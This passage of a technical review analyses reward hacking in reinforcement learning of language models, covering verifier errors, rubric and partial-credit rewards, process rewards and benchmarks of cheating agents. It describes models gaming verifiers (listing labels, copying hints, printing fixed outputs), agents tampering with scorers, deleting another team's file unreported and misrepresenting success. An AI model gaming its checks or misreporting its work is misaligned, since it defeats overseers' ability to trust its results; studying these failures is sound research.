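Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. The 200-token answer then scores about −21, a number that the software can easily compare with others. Their method, JEPO, maximises

E_z[log π(y* | x, z)] ≤ log E_z[π(y* | x, z)].

The right-hand side is the log-probability that the model reaches the reference answer by any line of reasoning. This is hard to maximise directly, so JEPO maximises the left-hand side, which is never larger than the right. A better version averages the probabilities from several rollouts before taking the logarithm, which brings the two sides closer.

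VeriFree and the method that uses the logarithm both also train the model to write the reference answer after its reasoning. VeriFree weights this training by the answer's probability, while the logarithm gives every rollout equal weight. Zhou and colleagues object to the equal weighting because it trains the model to write answers that contradict its reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference says 6, the model still learns to write 6. Tang and colleagues found that training on the reference answer should have a small weight for short mathematics answers but a large one for long proofs, where the reasoning is only an outline and the model still has to learn to write the proof.

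Of these experiments, the ones on proofs come closest to testing long open-ended answers. A model trained with JEPO assigned a higher probability to the reference proofs in a test set than a model trained by plain imitation did. This does not show that the JEPO model can write correct proofs. Tang and colleagues did not check the proofs it wrote, because even the best models of the time were poor at judging them.

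Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them:

r = (1/|y*|) Σ p_i,

where |y*| is the number of tokens in the reference and p_i the probability of its i-th token. This makes the score less sensitive to a single unexpected word. In their example, raising the first of three token probabilities from 0.01 to 0.05, with the others at 0.7 and 0.9, multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.537 to 0.55. They then subtract the score that the reference gets without any reasoning and set negative results to zero, so that only reasoning that helps earns a reward. Without this correction, an easily guessed reference would score well whatever the model wrote.

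Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, and it averaged 53.6 on seven benchmarks. A model trained using a specially trained judge averaged 52.0. The benchmarks had mostly short or multiple-choice answers, so this is weak evidence about advice or essays.

These methods may also not carry over to essays, because they score the reasoning by how likely it makes the reference answer and ignore the answer the model wrote. This does little harm when the answer is a number that follows from the reasoning. But most of an essay's quality lies in the text itself, and a good plan for a different essay could score poorly because it makes the reference less likely.

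### Scoring a list of criteria

A rubric splits the judgement into parts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own list of k criteria. A judge model decides whether the rollout y meets criterion j, which gives c_j = 1 or 0, and each criterion has a weight w_j. The reward is

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j.

A rubric whose only criterion is "the final answer is correct" gives the same reward as pass-or-fail grading. Gunjal and colleagues weight essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. They phrase pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation".

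Suppose the five requirements from the start of this section consist of two essential criteria, one important criterion, one optional criterion and one pitfall, with a total weight of 3.9. An answer that misses only the optional criterion scores 0.92, and one that misses only an essential criterion scores 0.74. Oddly, an empty answer could earn 0.23 for avoiding the pitfall, because it contains no misinformation.

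A language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually from a reference answer. Generic rubrics that use the same criteria for every prompt did worse because they leave out what a particular question needs. Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This did better than a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, where the fixed weights are hard to choose well. They tested several versions on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed rubrics from doctors.

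| Basis of the judge's overall rating | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for most of the improvement, and turning the reference into a rubric adds another 4.2 points. Some of that gain may come from training that resembles the test, since HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best rubric method still beat ratings of the answer alone, but by a relative margin of at most 7%.

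When a judge checks every rubric criterion separately, the number of verdicts grows quickly. With 16 rollouts per prompt, as in these experiments, 7 to 20 criteria require 112 to 320 verdicts for each prompt at each step. This makes a cheap judge attractive, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading models and found large differences in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used, agreed with the majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. A stronger and more expensive judge agreed on 92.1% of both. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected only 4.4% of all criteria but wrongly accepted 19.8%, and a model can learn to exploit these wrong acceptances.

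Rubrics can be used alongside pass-or-fail rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone.

### How a reward chain differs from a rubric

A rubric and a reward chain both replace one overall judgment with several named items, and both can draw those items from a reference answer. A designer can then look up which items earned the reward, which is harder with a learned reward model.

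A rubric and the keyword chain of Jiang and colleagues check their items differently. A rubric needs a judge model that can recognise an explanation of a risk in any wording, though the judge will sometimes be wrong. The keyword chain uses a fixed rule, which takes almost no compute and always gives the same score to the same text. But the rule misses a good explanation that uses different words, and it can reward a keyword in a sentence that makes no sense. In this respect the chain is closer to BLEU, except that it checks only for selected phrases rather than every word of the reference.

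The other difference is that a chain can take the order of an answer's points into account. Gunjal and colleagues require each rubric criterion to make sense by itself, and the weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of the points. Suppose two answers about a heart attack give the same advice, but one puts "call an ambulance" first and the other puts it last. A rubric gives both the same score unless a criterion mentions order, while a chain whose links are these steps can score the first answer higher.

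## How does rewarding only the accepted result let reward hacking grow?

No verifier is perfect. A program's tests can miss the inputs on which it fails, and a judge model can mark a wrong solution as a match. Wrong answers that the verifier passes are accepted errors. Under a pass-or-fail reward, correct answers and accepted errors both earn 1, and rejected answers earn 0. Training therefore makes correct answers and accepted errors more likely as a group, but the reward does not determine how the increase is split between them.

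In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out what does determine it. They studied an idealised form of RLVR in which the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer, and the model follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps.

### The simplest case

Suppose the model has three possible answers to a prompt: a correct one (G), an accepted error (H) and a rejected one (N). Each has its own adjustable score θ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

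p_G = e^(θ_G) / (e^(θ_G) + e^(θ_H) + e^(θ_N)),

and likewise for p_H and p_N. The verifier accepts with probability p = p_G + p_H, which is also the average reward. Training changes each score in proportion to its effect on p, so θ_G rises at the rate p_G(1 − p) and θ_H at the rate p_H(1 − p). The more often the model already gives an accepted answer, the faster that answer's score rises. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

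d/dt log(p_H / p_G) = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G).

Since 1 − p is positive, accepted errors gain on correct answers exactly when they are already the more common of the two.

In this example, the model starts out correct 1% of the time on a hard task and 30% of the time on an easy one, and it gives the accepted error 5% of the time on both. Solving the equations for both tasks gives the following course of training.

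| Answers the verifier accepts | Hard task: correct | Hard task: accepted error | Easy task: correct | Easy task: accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (6% and 35%) | 1.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 47.1% | 44.3% | 5.7% |
| 95% | 1.4% | 93.6% | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 1.4% |

On the easy task, training nearly eliminates the error. On the hard task, the correct answer almost triples in frequency at first, because training makes every answer that passes more frequent. It then falls below its starting level as the error replaces it. The average reward rises throughout both runs, so someone who watched only the reward would think they had gone equally well.

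The two tasks start with the same rate of accepted errors but different rates of correct answers. Reward hacking is a greater risk on hard tasks because difficulty makes correct answers rarer without necessarily making shortcuts rarer. For example, copying a hint takes no more skill on a hard problem than on an easy one.

The same imbalance appears in GRPO's groups. With 16 rollouts per group, 63% of the groups on the hard task contain at least one pass. In 76% of those, every passing rollout is an accepted error, so the update reinforces only errors. On the easy task, this happens in about 0.2% of the groups with a pass.

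### When all answers share the same weights

A language model has no separate score for each answer. Every answer depends on the same weights, so a change that makes one answer more likely also moves the others. Moya and colleagues' general condition takes this into account. For each kind of answer, let s be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that kind of answer more likely fastest. Let q = p_H / p be the share of accepted errors among accepted answers. This share grows if and only if

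(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share q, so this term is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same. An increase in the share can therefore lead to further increases.

The first term, leakage, is positive if the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. For example, if most rejected answers were badly formatted, and errors were easier to format neatly than correct solutions, learning to format answers would help the errors more. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it works against hack bias.

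In the three-answer case, leakage is always −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the threshold is one half. The threshold differs in other setups. Moya and colleagues built an artificial task with eight prompts, 48 possible answers to each and only four shared weights. Leakage began at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the share of accepted errors would grow from any starting value above one quarter. The verifier accepted two thirds of the answers at the start of every run.

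- When 10% of the accepted answers were errors at the start, reward and correctness rose together.
- At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell as the reward kept rising.
- At 50%, correctness fell throughout.

They then kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers, which changes the leakage. Correctness rose briefly and then fell with leakage of +1, but never fell with leakage of −3. Accepted errors can therefore displace correct answers even when they start as a minority, so a model that is usually right when it passes is not necessarily safe.

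A growing share of errors is also not yet reward hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, which requires the true reward to fall while the proxy rises. The probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q), and it falls when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt,

that is, when the shift towards errors costs more correct answers than the rise in acceptance adds. On the hard task in the table, this begins when the verifier accepts about 55% of the answers. Before that point, a designer who measured true correctness would have seen it improve.

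Moya and colleagues tested the mechanism with ordinary GRPO by training Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but errors in the earlier ones, so copying the hint produced an accepted error. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

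The three-answer rule would predict no change when the shares start out equal. The errors took over anyway, probably because a network learns to copy a hint more easily than to apply the rules. The researchers planted this shortcut and taught it to the model beforehand, so the experiment shows how completely an accepted error can take over but provides little evidence about how often that happens in practice.

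### What the training record leaves out

A training run's log records every prompt, answer, reward and update. Moya and colleagues prove that accepted errors cannot be detected from this log alone. Two worlds could have the same prompts, verifier and starting model, with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training takes the same course and leaves the same log. Any alarm computed from the log must then go off equally often in both.

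Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not help identify them. If the correct answers and the accepted errors were swapped, the log would again be the same, so any method of using it to label a given accepted answer must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. No adjustment to training that uses only the log can guarantee to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers, because an adjustment that reduces errors in one case reduces correct answers in the other.

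The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model is an adjustment of this kind. If K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the trained model's answers and the reference model's, the two models' probabilities of an accepted error can differ by at most √(K/2). At K = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. The penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction, and if the reference model makes many accepted errors, staying close to it preserves them.

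These theorems rule out only a guarantee based on reward curves, gradients or more verdicts from the same verifier. The log contains the full text of the answers, so anyone who can do the mathematics can still find the mistakes. To do so, they use knowledge that the log does not contain.

Moya and colleagues therefore added audits, which determine whether particular accepted answers are correct. Their method finds the change in the weights that would make the audited errors less likely, removes the part that would slow the rise in reward, and adds the rest to each update. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. These audits took no extra work because the researchers already knew every correct answer. For most real tasks, they would need a better verifier or a person to do the audits, and if a better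 verifier were practical to run throughout training, one could train with it instead.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a shortcut that nobody had put there on purpose. Their puzzles describe several trains and the cars they pull, and label each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the verifier checks only whether a rule gives every train in the puzzle the right label. The shortcut is to list the eastbound trains, which passes this check without explaining the labels.

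Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming all the trains and cars and running the model's answer again. A real rule still works because red cars are still red, but a list of names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails after the renaming.

The GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, produced shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained with it, produced none. Of the puzzles' 20 difficulty levels, the ten easier ones accounted for 40 shortcuts across all models and the ten harder ones for 458. One would expect this from the three-answer case, since a rule gets harder to find as the puzzles get more complex, while a list stays easy to write. GPT-5-mini produced more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, with none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

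GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it contains any of several named cars. Helff and colleagues suspect that training rewards concealment. A simpler explanation is that the prompt calls for a rule, and this wording is as close as a list can get to one.

The models in this comparison differ in much more than RLVR, so it cannot establish a cause. In a separate experiment, Helff and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training two copies of the same base model with the Olmo 3 method, changing only the verifier. With the original verifier, a gap between the reward and performance on renamed puzzles opened partway through training and kept widening. When the verifier used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcut, although it comes from a single kind of puzzle.

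*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of difficulty in games. The researchers planted shortcuts that a program could detect, such as a hidden file with the solution, and then made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most of the five models they tested cheated more often as the difficulty rose. The models were already trained, so this result doesn't show how training reinforces the use of shortcuts.

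### Tests that leak without anyone's help

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how ordinary, accidental gaps in a verifier affect training, which neither the hint nor the trains show. The experiment used MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 250 of the problems, using GRPO with groups of eight for 400 steps, and repeated the training with five random seeds. One version rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other used the extra tests instead. Zhang registered the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

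Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This check takes little compute, and it found 77 problems whose original tests let faulty programs pass. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on these problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. So one can predict before training where many of the wrongly rewarded programs will appear.

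Some of the extra tests are faulty, so a program that fails them is not always wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. If the same proportion holds on the leaky problems, about 22% of the rewarded programs there were wrong.

Yet the leak did little measurable harm. On problems outside the training set, the model trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 percentage points better, and Zhang estimates that the difference is probably at most 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps with three seeds each, and the share did not clearly grow in any of those runs either. But for one of these models, the test for growth would miss a rise of about four points more than half the time.

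This is consistent with Moya and colleagues, whose condition does not predict growth everywhere. On most of the problems, correct programs far outnumbered accepted errors, as in the easy task above. The errors also had no common trick. On the problem with the most errors, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs, and they looked like honest attempts. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Copying hints is rewarded on every prompt, so each success strengthens the habit for the next one, while a mistake in one program rarely helps with another.

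On problems where every passing program from the untrained model had failed the extra tests, the share of errors had almost no room to grow. In groups with both passes and failures on these problems, 94.6% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Only 14.9% of these groups contained a program that passed both sets of tests, compared with 98.8% on problems with no measured leak, so training on the worst problems rarely had a correct answer to reinforce. The experiment is good evidence that accidental leaks can be harmless for small models over a few hundred steps, but it does not rule out that a stronger model would find a trick that works on many problems at once.

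A low average error rate gives little protection if the verifier's errors are persistent, because the model can find the same error again. Zhang cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which RLVR tolerated up to 15% wrong verdicts with little loss, but those errors were random and redrawn each time, so they averaged out. A gap in a test suite, however, passes the same wrong program every time. Zhang also cites a theory by Rad and colleagues in which wrong answers die out as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The verifier on the hard task above easily meets that condition, since it accepts every correct answer and only about 5% of wrong ones, yet the accepted error still takes over.

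### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of 17 benchmarks, in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) says cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

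OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and its GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. High rates of cheating are avoidable, even for the most capable models. We cannot tell from these figures why the rates differ so much, because the companies train their models differently and the test does not isolate any part of the training.

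Rates also depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity problems. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test system's files. The worst model's pass rate was about five times its honest rate, so about four in five of its passes were accepted errors. If such a check were used as a training reward, that model would start well above the one-half threshold.

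In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work, 33% cheated. The rate appears to be lower in everyday use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026), of the research organisation Transluce, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

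### Verifier error and the single bit

The verifier's errors create the hack, and they are a separate fault from the coarseness of a single final reward. The claim that a single final reward invites hacking confuses the two. If the verifier accepted only correct answers, p_H would be zero and training could reinforce only correct answers, even with one bit per rollout. Helff and colleagues' renaming test is also pass-or-fail, and it removes the shortcut by changing which answers pass, without adding reward levels.

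A single pass-or-fail reward makes a flawed verifier more dangerous. An accepted error gets the same 1 as a correct answer, so it looks like a success in both the training update and the log. A nearly correct answer gets the same 0 as nonsense, so on a hard task the reward doesn't help the model improve from one to the other. Correct answers then stay rare, which allows accepted errors to take over. A reward for real progress could in principle make correct answers common early enough to prevent this.

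Extra reward levels help only if they carry information about correctness. In the digit task, a designer could give half a point for each of the last two digits. The reward would have three levels instead of two, but a copied hint would still earn full marks, and the model might discover copying sooner. Giving points for every correct digit in the string would rank the copied hint below the correct answer. Similarly, counting how many of three weak tests a program passes gives four levels, but a wrong program that passes all three still earns as much as a correct one.

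## Does partial or step-by-step credit reduce reward hacking?

Partial credit gives a finished answer one of several scores, while a process reward scores its individual steps. Either could in principle reduce reward hacking by rewarding honest but incomplete work, so that a hack is no longer the only rollout that gets any reward. But GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so raising the score for honest work can leave a hack reinforced just as strongly as before.

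### One hack among eight rollouts

Suppose a model cannot yet solve a problem. Seven of its eight rollouts are honest attempts that fall short, and the eighth is a hack that the verifier gives a score of 1. If the honest attempts score 0, the hack's advantage is 2.65. If partial credit gives every honest attempt 0.5, the hack's lead over the group's mean halves, from 0.875 to 0.4375. But the standard deviation also halves, and GRPO divides the lead by the standard deviation, so the advantage is still 2.65. The advantage falls only if the honest attempts get different scores, such as 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8.

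| Rewards of the seven honest rollouts | Reward of the hack | Advantage of the hack | Advantage of the best honest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 0 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| all 0.5 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1 | +1.75 | +0.95 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.88 | +1.64 |

For one hack in a group of G rollouts, the advantage is

A = √((G − 1) / (1 + G·s²/D²)),

where s is the standard deviation of the honest rewards and D is the hack's lead over their average. If all the honest attempts score the same, s is 0 and the advantage is √7 = 2.65 in a group of eight, however small the lead. Partial credit therefore weakens a hack only when it separates the honest attempts from one another, and the separation has to be large compared with the hack's lead. Some training methods subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With those, giving every honest attempt 0.5 would halve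 the hack's advantage.

In the last row of the table, the scorer gives the hack only 0.3, and training makes the hack less likely. This works much better than raising the scores for honest work, but the scorer has to detect what is wrong with the hack.

Something like the first row happened in *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A small model often failed to write a working program and instead copied the reference code it was supposed to improve on. The copies were probably the only rollouts with a positive reward, so normalising the advantages reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a stronger model, which made genuine successes more common. That model found subtler shortcuts, such as optimising the easy operations and leaving the slow ones to the existing library, so the researchers gave a reward of 0 to any answer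 that did this.

### Partial credit in coding experiments

Partial credit can itself cause reward hacking. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition problems in the programming language Lua. A program that passed every test earned 1, and one that ran without an error but gave wrong output earned 0.2. The average partial reward rose faster than the full reward. The model often introduced its answer as a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Models trained this way solved fewer new problems than the project's comparison model, especially on problems from the same source as the training set.

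Under GRPO, even a reward of 0.2 can strongly reinforce a hack. If seven programs crash and one prints "0" to earn the 0.2, that program has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had earned 1. If one of the other seven solves the problem instead of crashing, the advantage of the printed "0" drops to 0.15. The small reward therefore reinforces this hack most on hard problems, where partial credit is supposed to help.

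Partial credit can also fail when a task has several requirements of unequal difficulty. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares two rewards for tasks with two requirements. One gives 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gives 1 for meeting both and otherwise 0. When the model started out much better at one requirement, partial credit sometimes taught it only that one, while the pass-or-fail reward taught it both. This is probably because answers meeting only the easy requirement are so common at first that they receive most of the reinforcement. In other cases with equally uneven starting points, the model learned both requirements quickly from partial credit but failed to learn from the pass-or-fail reward.

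Designers can reduce the reward for passing only the easy tests. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the fraction of tests that a program passes before its first failure. With ten tests, the first five are then worth 0.25 in total and the last five 0.75. *Beyond Binary* (2026) weights each test by its difficulty, because a plain count misguides training when some tests are harder than others.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives partial credit at six levels, which a program reaches by passing tests with increasingly long inputs. A program at one level has also passed all the levels below it, so the score equals the average of six pass-or-fail rewards. This made the reward smoother but did not raise the final share of problems solved, because adding up the same test results differently gives no new information about why a program failed. The experiment did not measure hacking, but the same explanation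 applies, since the score also gives no new information about whether a passing program deserved to pass.

To rank honest failures against each other, a scorer needs some evidence of how far each attempt got. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gets this evidence by having a second copy of the model insert print statements into the agent's program, which report stages such as loading the data and training a model. A program that fails completely scores −10, and each stage reached adds 0.1. This ranks the failures in a group that has no successes. But if a hack scored 0 while seven failures ranged from −10 to −9.5, the formula above would still give the hack an advantage of 2.64, because the failures' scores differ much less from each other than from the hack's score.

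### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

In mathematics, a right answer can come from a kind of hack. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning. In a Miracle Step, the model suddenly writes the correct result after a derivation that fails or makes no sense. In their example, a model has to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tries two wrong pairs, then writes down the right one without deriving it, checks it only for n = 1, and declares the problem solved.

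The model may be remembering these answers from pretraining. When Mang and colleagues made it answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of the problems with other kinds of invalid reasoning. A reward for the final answer reinforces a remembered answer as strongly as a derived one.

Mang and colleagues' alternative reward uses a rubric for each problem, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small scoring model reads the problem, the rubric and the whole solution, and gives a score from 0 to 10. They trained the same base model for 200 steps with either this score or a pass-or-fail reward for the final answer. The rubric reward cut Miracle Steps from 175 to 50. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one properly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Errors that did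 not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

This is good evidence that grading the reasoning can reduce a hack, but the method gives each finished solution a single score, as with partial credit, rather than rewarding each step. The new reward has more levels than the old one and also depends on the reasoning, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes. The calculation with eight rollouts suggests that grading the reasoning matters more, because a scorer that detects the missing derivation lowers the hack's own score.

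Gemini also supplied the scores used to train the small scoring model and judged the final solutions. Human reviewers mostly agreed with Gemini's judgements and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, but Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from that of Gemini's ability. Of the solutions the scoring model rated 10 out of 10, 17.6% contained invalid reasoning, and a model trained for longer might learn to exploit this.

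### Learned scores for each step

Uesato and colleagues (2022) studied feedback on the individual steps of solutions to mathematical word problems, as an alternative to feedback on the final answer. Lightman and colleagues (2023) then developed the idea on a large scale. People labelled every reasoning step to produce a dataset called PRM800K (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). A network trained on such labels to score new steps is called a process reward model.

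DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model but abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are often poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek still found these models useful for choosing the best of several finished answers, which is safer because the model that writes the answers does not adapt to the scorer.

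*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the hacking to how training combines the step scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. In one rollout from their training, the first three of nine steps planned the solution, and the other six tried to carry it out but made several mistakes. Adding up the scores gave the planning steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. All six solution steps got negative credits. The scorer had rated one of them at +0.90, but the mistakes after it brought its credit below zero. Updates like this make planning more likely and solving less likely, and the trained models learned to plan at length without solving anything.

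Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's reward, and later steps get nothing. The software approximates this by changing each step reward r_i to

r_i* = r_i · e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T),

and then adding up the results as usual. Low rewards get large weights, and as T approaches 0, only the worst step counts. In the nine-step example, all the credits become negative and the largest reduction falls on the first wrong step. A model can no longer raise its credit by adding more well-rated steps.

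The test used about 8,000 mathematics problems and a process reward model trained on PRM800K. With summed step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to around 30. With the minimum step reward instead of the sum, the average reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 for a pass-or-fail reward on the final answer. The minimum also needed only about 30% as many training steps as the pass-or-fail reward to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

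The minimum delayed hacking but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without using the steps after it, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that used PURE with process rewards alone. The score of 49.3 comes from the best saved version of the model, so it does not reflect the drop in correct answers.

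Adding a pass-or-fail reward for the final answer on about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and raised the average score across the five benchmarks to 53.3. Most of the rise came from a single benchmark of 40 problems, and on the other four the three methods differ by less than a point on average. The improvement in stability is more convincing than the higher average. The final-answer reward limited hacking of the step-by-step reward, which is the opposite of what one would expect if single final rewards were the main cause of hacking.

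Combining process rewards with an answer check does not always prevent reward hacking either. In another run, with the process rewards doubled, the answer check began to pass long, repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Credit for useful questions

Step credit can be calculated without a learned scorer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a language model on simulated medical cases that allowed exact calculation. In their diagnostic task, the model starts with an incomplete case, can ask about any of 18 findings, and then chooses one of five actions. The final reward is the value of that action minus 0.03 for each question.

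With this reward alone, the model learned to ask too few questions. In one simulated emergency, its most common response was to ask one question and admit the patient, which earned a reward of 0.17. Four questions followed by emergency treatment would have earned 0.83.

Murphy and Saenz then added credit for each answer that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. If H_t is the entropy of the possible conditions after question t, the added credit is

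λ · Σ_t (H_(t−1) − H_t) = λ · (H_0 − H_n),

where n is the number of questions and λ sets the strength of the credit. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on how much uncertainty the whole conversation removed. Repeating a question earns nothing, and no number of questions can earn more than λ·H_0. The summed scores in Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no such limit, so the model could earn more by adding steps. The credit here comes from individual questions, but GRPO still receives the total as one number for the whole conversation.

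The table gives results on new cases, scored without the extra credit. The third column is the share of moderate-risk cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best possible policy.

| Training | Average value | Moderate-risk cases with a near-best attempt | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Final reward only | 0.285 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Final reward and step credit | 0.313 | 67% | 2.1 |

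The two trained rows are averages over three runs. The average values overlap between runs, so the better evidence is the improvement on the 35 moderate-risk cases. There were only two high-risk cases, too few to tell whether step credit makes emergencies safer. Even with step credit, the model asked far fewer questions than the best policy, which asks roughly 3.9.

The right credit strength, λ, also depends on the task. In a dosing task, a useful question reduced entropy by about 0.33, so the credit offsets the penalty for asking it when λ is around 0.1. The model asked 1.2 questions on average at λ = 0.03, 2.7 at λ = 0.1, and 4.1 at λ = 0.2. The best policy asked 2.8, close to the model's average at λ = 0.1, but the model's average value at that setting was slightly lower than with the final reward alone. In a third task, deciding whether to renew prescriptions, step credit preserved careful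 questioning early in training, but the benefit later disappeared.

The study is better evidence about shortcuts than about reward hacking in the strict sense. The model trained with step credit scored higher on diagnosis, even when measured by the final reward used to train the other model. The other model had therefore not learned the best way to earn its reward, rather than having learned to earn it in a way the designers did not intend.

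### Withholding credit for later outcomes

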